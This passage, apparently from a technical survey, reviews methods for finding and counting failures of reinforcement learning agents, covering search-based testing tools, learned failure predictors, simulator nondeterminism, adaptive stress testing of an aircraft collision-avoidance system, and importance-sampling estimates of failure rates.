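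The biggest limitation is that these agents failed often, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether STARLA works on agents that rarely fail. The Cart-Pole agent kept the pole up for only 124 of 200 steps on average and failed in a third of its random episodes. If an agent failed once in a thousand episodes, the initial 1,500 episodes would contain only one or two failures. The forest would then have to learn mostly from failures during the agent's training, when its policy was different.

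### Searching for unfair outcomes

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, adapt the approach to teams of agents. A team can earn a high total reward while one member gets almost nothing, for example when one robot in a fleet stands idle. They measure how evenly the $N$ agents share the reward with Jain's fairness index, where $x_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

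$J$ is 1 if all agents earn the same and $1/3$ if one of three agents earns everything. In a pursuit task, three predators lose reward in proportion to their distance from their prey. If their totals are −10, −10 and −40, $J = 3600/5400 = 0.67$, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the episode counts as a fairness failure.

A low index does not prove that the policy is at fault, because a predator that starts far from the prey will earn less than the others even if it plays perfectly. FairTest does not check whether a fairer outcome was possible.

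FairTest keeps STARLA's splicing, mutation and MOSA selection. Its three scores are the fairness index, a random forest's predicted probability that the episode is fair, and a measure of how certain the agents are about their actions. FairTest mainly adds a filter for candidate episodes. In each of three rounds, it generates 7,500 random candidates and keeps 1,500. It gives priority to candidates that no other candidate dominates on predicted fairness and certainty, then adjusts the number to 1,500 while keeping the scores spread out. It filters the spliced and mutated episodes in the same way.

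Wang and Xie tested FairTest on three tasks: moving to landmarks, collecting food and chasing prey. Each task had three agents. They trained the agents with IQL, in which each agent learns separately, and QMIX, which trains them together. The table gives the average number of fairness failures over ten runs. GMT is a tool that generates unfamiliar starting states.

| Task and training method | Random | STARLA | GMT | FairTest |
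|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 39 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 44 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 2,304 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 1,555 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883 | 202 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 238 | 273 | 1,931 |

STARLA found fewer failures than random testing in all six cases. Wang and Xie applied it to teams and to a type of failure it was not designed for, so this is not a direct replication. Still, random testing found unfair outcomes in only about 0.5% of landmark episodes, so the results add to the doubts about how well STARLA works when failures are rare.

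FairTest's lead over random testing is probably overstated. Every method supposedly had a budget of 18,000 episodes, yet FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the food task. Its random candidates alone amount to 22,500 episodes, so the budget apparently excludes them. If they came on top of the 18,000, a fair comparison would give random testing 40,500 episodes. If random testing kept its observed failure rates over those episodes, FairTest would still find about twice as many failures in the food and pursuit tasks, down from four or five times as many. In the landmark task, it would find five or six times as many, down from 11 to 13 times.

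Most of the advantage comes from the filter. In the pursuit task with IQL, Wang and Xie found 908 failures with no fitness functions, 1,046 with all three, and 4,523 after adding the filter. With QMIX, the numbers were 441, 469 and 1,931. If the filtered version also ran candidates that weren't counted, these figures overstate the filter's effect.

The forest's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Adding reward information raised its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random unfair episode as less fair than a random fair one) from 0.882 to 0.997 for IQL, but the fairness index is calculated from those same rewards. Once a candidate has run, a tester could compute the index directly instead of predicting it.

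Varying episodes that are already unfair is an effective way to find failures, but many of those failures may be alike. In the food task with IQL, GMT found about a third as many failures as FairTest, but its failures covered slightly more of the state space (99.1% of the grid cells, compared with 98.5%).

### What later methods kept

FairTest is unusual in keeping episode splicing. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and Briand, 2023) kept the Q-value groups and the learned failure predictor but used them to warn of danger while an agent is running. It monitors real episodes rather than spliced ones, so impossible joins do not arise.

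Other researchers apply genetic search with several objectives to the environment configuration instead. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) search for test scenarios that are likely to fail and different from one another. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* does not use a genetic algorithm, but it also avoids intervening in the episode after the agent's first action, to keep the scenario authentic. Any failure then results from the agent's own decisions, based on what it actually observed. However, every new configuration needs a full simulation unless the tester can predict which ones are worth running.

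## Learned predictors of failure

In driving and similar tasks, a single simulator run can take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds a run, a search that scores 5,000 configurations to find one good test needs about 42 hours. A small neural network can score them in seconds, so the search can use the network's predictions as its fitness function and run the simulator only on the configurations that look most dangerous. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate model.

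A predictor can be fairly inaccurate and still help. If 1% of random configurations make the agent fail, 100 random tests find about one failure. If a fifth of the configurations that a predictor selects make the agent fail, 100 selected tests find about 20. The simulator still runs every selected test, so wrongly predicting a failure wastes a run but doesn't produce a false failure. Failures that the predictor rates as safe are more worrying, because nobody runs those tests.

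### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A predictor has to learn from examples of failure, but a well-trained agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took their examples from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The agent had already played those episodes, so they needed no extra episodes to collect the examples. To choose a test, they drew many configurations at random and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

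The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions, only less often. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

$$P(\text{failure}) = g(c)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g(c)$ is the difficulty of configuration $c$ and $h(\theta)$ the weakness of version $\theta$ of the agent. Suppose an early version leaves the road on 40% of sharp bends and 4% of gentle ones, and the final version on 0.1% and 0.01%. A predictor trained on the early version gets the final agent's probabilities badly wrong but still ranks the bends correctly, and it has 400 times as many failures to learn from.

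The assumption does not hold if late training changes which situations are hard for the agent. An agent that has learned to slow down for sharp bends may now fail elsewhere, so a tester who relied on the log would test the wrong roads. The earliest failures are also of little use, because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and on controlling a humanoid robot, and found failures several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing. Random testing could miss an agent's failures entirely, in some cases even when it used as much computing as training had.

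The same predictor helps to estimate how often the agent fails. A plain count would be too high, because the tests favour dangerous configurations. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,y_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of a configuration in normal use, and $q$ is its probability in testing. If icy roads are ten times as common in the tests as in normal use, a failure on an icy road counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average only if every configuration that can fail has some chance of being selected.

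### INDAGO: searching with the predictor

Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO takes a promising configuration and makes it harder for the agent, rather than just picking the best of a random sample. They tested it on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar.

INDAGO first trains a classifier on the log to predict the probability that a configuration leads to failure. A configuration consists of 24 numbers in Parking and DonkeyCar and 47 in Humanoid. After Biagiola and Tonella dropped the first 30% of each log, between 194 and 270 failures remained per task, among thousands of successes. A classifier could score well on such data by always predicting success, so they gave each class a weight of $N/(2n)$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $n$ the number in that class. For example, with 200 failures among 6,000 episodes, a failure has a weight of 15 and a success about 0.5.

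The classifiers were weak. In DonkeyCar, only 25% of the held-out configurations that the classifier flagged had failed, and it flagged only 12% of all failures. The figures were 24% and 17% in Parking, and 62% and 48% in Humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella chose classifiers with few false alarms, even though they missed many failures, because false alarms would mislead the search.

The search is either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm, and it can start from random configurations or from failures in the log. To decide what to change, INDAGO calculates how strongly each input affects the prediction:

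1. Compute the derivative of the predicted failure probability with respect to each input.
2. Pick the input with the largest effect.
3. Change it in the direction that raises the prediction, and keep the result only if the configuration is valid.

In Parking, for example, the classifier may predict a higher chance of failure as the car's initial heading turns away from the target spot. INDAGO then turns the initial heading further away instead of making a random change. Each search had five seconds to produce a test, or 30 seconds in DonkeyCar.

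Each method that generates tests produced 100 configurations per run. The table gives the average number that made the agent fail, and the failures from re-running configurations in the log. All INDAGO searches in the table use the derivatives.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random sample, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
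| INDAGO, hill climbing from random configurations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Re-running logged failures unchanged | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Every method that used the log did at least as well as random testing, so training failures carry information about the final agent. The evidence that the search itself helps is much weaker. When the genetic algorithm started from random configurations, it found no more failures than sampling in any of the three tasks. Most of its lead in Parking and DonkeyCar came from starting at known failures, and in Parking, re-running those failures without any search would have found more. The exception is Humanoid, where hill climbing from random starts found four failures and re-running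 the log found only one.

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing from logged failures because it found more varied failures than the genetic algorithm. Bartlett and colleagues later made variety a second objective of the search.

#### When the log contains few failures

Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents on easier versions of the tasks. After filtering, the logs contained only 17 failures in Parking and 13 in DonkeyCar, too few for a good classifier. So they trained a second kind of predictor on near misses. In DonkeyCar it predicts how far the car will stray from the centre of the track, and in Humanoid how close the robot's torso will come to the height that counts as a fall.

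Hill climbing with this predictor, from random starts, found 12 failures in Humanoid and 10 in DonkeyCar, compared with three in each for the classifier. In Parking, both found three. There the predictor estimated how long the episode would take, a poor sign of danger because a car may start far from its spot. Near misses can therefore make up for a lack of failures, but only with a good measure of them.

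### Stale labels and replayed failures

Each label in the log applies to the version of the agent that played the episode, and the final agent may behave differently. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran logged configurations with the final agents for the same three tasks. In Parking, 71 recorded failures passed and 20 recorded successes failed. The log's failure rate of 2.6% implies about 118 recorded failures among the 4,547 re-run configurations, so roughly 60% of the failure labels were out of date.

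In Humanoid, 439 failures turned into successes and 406 successes into failures, and in DonkeyCar the numbers were 227 and 291. An agent that had simply improved would have turned many more failures into successes than the reverse. Staleness probably explains only part of these changes, because neither simulator is deterministic and the label of a configuration that fails half the time can change by chance.

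Earlier evaluations treated the recorded labels as correct, so they partly measured how well a predictor identified the failures of agents that nobody would deploy.

The other problem is that a search can return a failure it started from. INDAGO's searches keep the best configuration found so far, so if no change raises the predicted chance of failure, they return the old failure. When Xu and colleagues combined INDAGO's genetic algorithm with their own predictor on DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. INDAGO's 42 failures in DonkeyCar may also include many copies.

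Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure as new only if its configuration does not match a recorded failure. This is a mild correction, because a slightly altered copy of an old failure still counts as new if any of its numbers differs after rounding to four decimal places.

### DreamTest: imagining the episode

INDAGO's classifier is trained only on how each episode began and whether it failed, although the log records every step in between. DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' predictor, uses those steps to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment changes from one step to the next. DreamTest can then predict how an episode would unfold from a new configuration without running the simulator or the agent.

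The model describes each moment with two lists of numbers. The first, $h_t$, summarises what has happened so far, and the second, $z_t$, is a random draw that represents what remains uncertain. An imagined episode, or rollout, proceeds as follows:

1. One network converts the configuration $c$ into an initial summary $h_0$, and another draws $z_0$ from a distribution that depends on $h_0$.
2. An output network, or head, predicts the agent's next action $\hat a_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$.
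3. A recurrent network updates the summary, $h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, \hat a_t, e_c)$. Here $e_c$ is an encoded copy of the configuration, which keeps the shape of the road available when the imagined car reaches a bend.
4. The model draws a new $z_t$ based on $h_t$.
5. Other heads predict the next observation, the reward, the probability $d_t$ that the episode ends at this step, and a failure score $y_t$.
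6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

During training, the model compares its predictions with the log. The failure head learns only from the last step of each recorded episode, because a car that crashes at step 200 may have been driving well at step 50. Training also penalises the difference between the state the model infers with the real observation and the state it predicts without that observation, because the model has no real observations during a rollout.

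A rollout's score weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

$$s = \sum_t \Big(\prod_{i<t}(1-d_i)\Big)\, d_t\, y_t.$$

Suppose a rollout has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9:

| Step | Still running | Ends here | Failure prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
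| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

The score is the sum of the contributions, 0.605. DreamTest averages the scores of several rollouts, which differ because of the random draws. Only the ranking of the results is meaningful. Xu and colleagues show the model extra failures during training, so a result of 0.605 does not mean a 60.5% chance of failure.

#### How well it predicts and what it finds

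Xu and colleagues measure predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when failures rank near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate. The table uses labels from the final agent. Its last two rows count new failures among 50 proposed tests, using the best combination of predictor and search, with ten trained copies of each predictor averaged together.

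| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area: random ranking | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Area: INDAGO's classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Area: best of five earlier predictors | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Area: DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| New failures: best earlier predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| New failures: DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's advantage is statistically significant by both measures in Parking and DonkeyCar, but by neither in Humanoid when compared with the best earlier predictor. With a single copy of each predictor, DreamTest found 12.7 new failures in Humanoid and the best alternative found 11.7.

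The choice of search matters almost as much as the predictor. DreamTest got its best result in Parking with hill climbing, but in the other two tasks it did best by ranking 3,000 random configurations and running the top 50. With the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, it found only 3.8 new failures, fewer than INDAGO's classifier found with the same search. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can keep the search stuck around a known failure. A tester can't know in advance which search will work best, but ranking looks like a safe default because DreamTest beat all the earlier predictors in all three tasks when they all used ranking.

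Random testing found fewer than one new failure in 50 tests on DonkeyCar, although the final agent failed on 12.8% of the configurations from the log, a rate that would give about six failures in 50 tests. The randomly generated roads were apparently easier than the ones in the log.

#### Whether imagining helps

To check whether the rollouts were necessary, Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from its encoding of the configuration. On the recorded labels, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. Humanoid's configuration is the robot's starting posture and movement, which may largely determine whether it falls, while a driving agent's failure depends on how it handles the whole road.

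DreamTest's imagined episodes are crude. After 30 steps, the average error in DonkeyCar was 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for a method that always predicts the average training episode. An imagined car can also keep driving past the point where the real one crashed. DreamTest can still rank configurations usefully because ranking doesn't require predicting the exact moment of the crash.

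Training takes about 20 minutes per copy in Parking and Humanoid and an hour in DonkeyCar, so training ten copies one after another for Parking takes about 200 minutes. In that time, random testing could run 400 tests at 30 seconds each and, at Parking's 1% failure rate, would find about four failures. With one-second tests, it would find about 120. Xu and colleagues count failures per simulator run, so their results don't show this difference. DreamTest makes most sense when the simulator is slow or when the tester can reuse the trained model many times.

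### Prior Random Testing: using the task itself

People can often guess where an agent will struggle without consulting a log. For example, balancing a pole is harder if the pole starts out moving fast, and landing is harder after a strong sideways push. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* bases a method called Prior Random Testing (PRT) on such guesses. PRT spreads tests evenly over the possible configurations but begins where the task looks hardest. It needs no trained predictor and does not use the results of earlier tests.

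PRT places each new test far from the existing ones. Finding the farthest point is very hard with many inputs, so PRT chooses a value for one input at a time. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and has been tested at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next value is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, while the middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest tests. The value after that is 0.5.

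With several inputs, PRT starts with the one whose gap is largest relative to its range. It chooses a value, keeps only the existing tests close to that value, and moves on to the remaining inputs. It also adds a little randomness to each value.

The edges get tested early because the distance to an edge counts in full, while a point inside a gap is at most half the gap's width from its neighbours. This suits Cart-Pole, where the hardest starts are at the edges of the allowed range. In Mountain Car, the hardest start seems to be at rest near the bottom of the valley, so PRT rearranges the range. For positions between −1 and 0, it replaces $x$ with

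$$x' = \begin{cases} -1.5 - x & \text{if } x \le -0.5,\\ -0.5 - x & \text{if } x > -0.5. \end{cases}$$

Both edges then map to −0.5, so PRT starts in the middle. It does the same with velocity.

#### Tests until the first failure

The experiments used agents that had failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests, over 20 runs, that each method needed to find a first failure. MDPFuzz is the fuzzer that favours low returns and unfamiliar sequences of states.

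| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. In Cart-Pole, every successful episode has the same return, so the return cannot guide a fuzzer, and a rough human guess works much better. In Humanoid, PRT's advantage over two other search methods was not statistically significant.

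The guess for Mountain Car was slightly wrong. The failures clustered near −0.3 instead of −0.5, in an area surrounded by low returns, and MDPFuzz found them with fewer tests. However, MDPFuzz also needed 2,000 preliminary tests, which its reported time of 4.7 seconds apparently leaves out, since they would have taken over nine seconds at the speed of the other runs. With them included, PRT would be well ahead.

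These results show only how quickly PRT finds one failure. Its tests don't concentrate around that failure, so another method may be better at finding other failures in the same cluster. PRT's results also can't be compared with DreamTest's. The Humanoid agent in the PRT experiments failed in about 0.1% of random tests, while the one Xu and colleagues tested failed on 6.6% of logged configurations, and the two groups varied the starting posture by different amounts.

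The researchers also trained agents on three tasks, using three algorithms for each, and plotted where the agents failed. Within a task, many of the failures were in the same hard regions whichever algorithm had trained the agent, so after retraining, a tester can probably reuse a good guess about where failures are. There were also isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT can find only by spreading its tests evenly. That works with two inputs, but Humanoid has 47. A space with 47 inputs has about 140 trillion corners, so knowing that the hardest starts are at the edges narrows the search very little.

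## Randomness in the agent and the environment

An agent can pass a test and then fail the same test on the next run. A tester who runs each test only once can mistake bad luck for a weakness, or miss a weakness because the agent got lucky. Many searches still score each test on a single run.

### Where chance enters

Chance can come from several places:

- The starting state: Mountain Car draws the car's position at random, but this source disappears once the test specifies the position.
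- The transitions: wind, slippery ground and other road users can change what follows from the same action.
- The sensors: a simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may drop some weak readings to imitate a real one.
- The agent: a stochastic policy samples its actions, and Tappler and colleagues note that a learned policy may also have to break ties between actions.
- The simulator: computations that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result.

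In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) describe a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that follows written instructions using camera images. The model turns random noise into movements, so the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next. They also tested a wheeled robot whose controller takes a varying amount of time to process each image. A short delay changes which image the robot steers by, so its path varies without any programmed randomness.

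*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) separates intentional randomness, such as dropped lidar readings, from unintentional effects, such as those of parallel computing. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its pseudo-random draws, makes only the intentional randomness repeatable, and the tester needs access to the seed to do so. In CARLA, other cars turn in random directions at junctions, and Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to control this when they wrote *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024).

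### What a few runs can tell

When the outcome varies, each test has a probability of failure, and a single run is only a sample. As with the repeated actions in the search for boundary states, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss a failure of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that $n$ passes leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

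If an agent passes all ten runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. The bound falls to 3% after a hundred passes and 0.3% after a thousand, or roughly $3/n$ for $n$ passes. The rate is also uncertain when a few runs fail. If three runs out of ten fail, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

The same equation shows how long it takes to see a failure at all. The Lunar Lander agent that Mazouni and Gotlieb tested failed from about 0.5% of starts. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, a tester needs

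$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-0.005)} \approx 598$$

random episodes. Measuring the rate takes far more. To get a standard error of a tenth of the rate, the tester needs about 20,000 episodes.

If an agent fails in one of every million episodes, a tester needs to run about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 18 seconds per episode, the time Kang and colleagues needed in CARLA, this would take 1.7 years on one machine.

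### Finds that are only luck

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing in each of 1,000 configurations. Running each configuration once produces about 50 failures. The configurations that failed are no more dangerous than the rest, although they appear to be. An agent that always fails in 50 configurations and never in the others would produce about as many failures.

The tester can distinguish the two agents by re-running each of the 50 failures ten times. The first agent fails in about 25 of the 500 new runs, and the second fails in all 500. A 5% failure rate may also be unacceptable, but it needs a different repair because the first agent is unreliable everywhere. The original failures shouldn't count towards the new estimate, because the tester picked those configurations for having failed.

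Randomness also distorts the scores that guide a search. Suppose the score is the car's smallest distance from an obstacle, and on each of 1,000 roads it averages 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 single runs will be about 1.8 metres. The search would build its next tests on that road, even though it is no harder than the others. A hill climber that never re-runs its current best test may also get stuck there, because few neighbouring tests can match a score that was low by chance.

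*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) distinguishes soft flakiness, where a test's score varies between runs, from hard flakiness, where the test switches between pass and fail. Across five driving set-ups, 4% to 68% of random tests showed notable soft flakiness and 1% to 74% showed hard flakiness. Hard flakiness can affect more tests than notable soft flakiness because even a tiny change in score can cross the pass mark.

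They also compared two versions of random testing. One ran each test once, and the other ran each test several times and kept the worst score. The second version found considerably more failures. Repetition alone explains part of that gain, since a test that fails 5% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Failure counts from two papers are therefore hard to compare if only one used repeated runs.

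### Unstable simulators

Osikowicz and colleagues measured how often the verdict of a driving test changes when the test is repeated. In the CARLA simulator, they ran TransFuser++, a network that drives using camera and lidar data, on 220 short routes. The verdict changed between runs on 43.6% of the routes, and the requirement to avoid collisions with other vehicles was among the most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they tested a driver trained with PPO, and the verdict changed in only 3 of 1,000 tests.

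The agents and the tests also differed, so the simulators may not explain the whole gap. Small variations rarely change whether a driver passes a test if it keeps well away from other cars. The number of repetitions matters too, because a test with a 5% failure rate would show up as unstable in ten runs only 40% of the time.

The simulator causes some failures. Amini and colleagues show a CARLA test that was uneventful in one run, but in another the car left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building for no apparent reason. A failure count would include that crash unless someone watched the recording and excluded it.

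One remedy is to run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for tests that score badly in all of them by similar amounts. This filters out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it would also filter out a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. Each test also takes at least two runs.

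Valle and colleagues shorten failing tests instead. In their example, the wheeled robot leaves its track at the 17th recorded point of a route. The method starts the robot halfway along, at the ninth point, and checks over repeated runs whether the same kind of failure still occurs. If it does, the method moves the start even later. If not, it restores part of what it cut. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which helps developers find the cause.

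But that higher rate doesn't apply to the original test. Suppose the robot reaches a bend too fast in 30% of full runs and leaves the track in 90% of those runs. The full test fails in 27% of runs, but a short test that starts at the bend at that speed fails in 90%.

### Fixing the seed or repeating the run

If a seed controls all the randomness, the simplest approach is to fix it. One run then shows whether a test passes or fails, and the search can compare scores without noise. But the tester doesn't learn what would happen with other seeds. When Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the seed in Lunar Lander, they also fixed the shape of the ground. The search could vary only the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start, and the 0.5% failure rate applies to a single landscape.

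A fixed seed may stop producing the same situation once the agent changes. If a retrained driving agent reaches a junction a second later than the old one did, the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order and send the other cars elsewhere. The new agent could then pass because the traffic was easier, so comparing the two agents requires running both on many seeds.

Repeating runs keeps the randomness but leaves fewer runs for new configurations. With 10,000 episodes, a tester can run 10,000 configurations once or 1,000 configurations ten times. Running 1,000 configurations once and repeating only the failures takes fewer episodes, about 1,500 in the example with a 5% failure rate. But a configuration that fails in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing its first run, in which case the tester won't repeat it.

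Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is unstable. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three set-ups (F1 combines precision and recall). A tester could use such predictions to decide which passing tests to repeat.

The rule for counting failures also matters. Biagiola and Tonella counted a configuration as a failure only if it failed in more than five of ten runs. A configuration that fails 80% of the time has a 97% chance of meeting that threshold, but one that fails 30% of the time has only a 5% chance. The rule therefore detects repeatable failures well but usually misses less frequent ones, even though a car that crashes in 30% of runs is still dangerous.

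### Searching over the disturbances

The third response is to search over the random events themselves, since Pang and colleagues found that random disturbances rarely make a good driver crash. In adaptive stress testing, a second program chooses disturbances, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, at every step, while the system under test stays unchanged. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail.

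Almost any driver will crash if another car swerves into its lane at the last moment, so finding just any failure is of little use. The aim is to find the likeliest sequence of disturbances $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$ that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of a disturbance in state $s_t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states. Suppose three moderate gusts, each with probability 0.1, would crash a lander, and so would one severe gust with probability 0.01. Leaving aside the calm steps, the three gusts together have probability 0.001, so the single gust is the likelier path to failure.

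The searching program receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step. These rewards sum to the log-probability of the sequence, so more likely sequences receive a higher total. At the end, the program receives a bonus $R_E$ for a failure, or $-d$ if there was none, where $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure. This distance helps guide the search before it has found its first failure.

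The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for a collision to outscore a more probable near miss. Suppose a collision has a log-probability of −40 and a ten-metre near miss has −5. With $R_E = 0$, the totals are −40 for the collision and −15 for the near miss after subtracting its distance, so the search returns the near miss. With $R_E = 100$, the collision scores 60 and the search returns it instead.

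Because the search is itself a decision problem with rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. Their aircraft software hid its internal state, so the search chose a seed for each step rather than the disturbance itself:

1. From the starting state, follow the seeds that have led to high total rewards, with a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely tried.
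2. At points with enough visits, add a new random seed.
3. On reaching a new point in the tree, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.
5. Repeat, and return the best sequence found in any run.

The program can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there. This works only if the seeds control all the randomness, so the simulator can't have any unintentional variation.

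#### The aircraft experiment

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical course. The study defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The experiment used 100 starting situations for two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic. The search varied how the pilots flew when not following an instruction. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. With 2,000 iterations per situation, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, the search again found near collisions, while random sampling found none.

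In some of these cases, an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider this even less likely in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that was not simulated. The most likely failure in a simulation may therefore be unlikely in reality if the tester supplies unrealistic probabilities.

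A search with three aircraft found near collisions in 25 of 100 situations. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Finding a likely path to a failure doesn't show that the system could have avoided it. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, with the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one failed. Across 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near collision. A second search, with the roles reversed, found 39 in which only TCAS did.

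This resembles Kang and colleagues' check with a second agent, but it is weaker evidence. Once the two systems give different instructions, the pilots can behave differently even with the same seeds, so TCAS may have been tested in an easier situation.

The most likely single path may also belong to an unlikely kind of failure. Suppose one sequence of gusts that causes a crash has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 different sequences of sensor errors that also cause a crash each have a probability of one in ten million. Sensor errors then cause a crash in one run in a thousand, but the search returns the gusts. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises such searches for tending to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

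### From failures to a failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. The first two don't show how often failures occur, because a search deliberately picks dangerous tests. In the aircraft experiment, the search found a near collision for 18% of the starting situations. But a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in only about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters.

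Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues combined with a failure predictor, can recover the rate if the tester knows how much the sampling favoured each test. For sequences of disturbances, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \prod_t \frac{p(x_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{q(x_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $y_i$ is again 1 for a failure, and $p$ and $q$ are now the normal and testing probabilities of a single disturbance.

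Say a lander crashes only if a strong gust hits it in each of its last three steps, and each gust normally has a probability of 0.01. The true failure rate is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If the tester raises the probability of each gust to 0.5, an eighth of the runs fail, so 1,000 runs produce about 125 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$, and the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{125 \times 0.000008}{1{,}000} = 0.000001.$$

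The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need around 140 million runs to be as precise.

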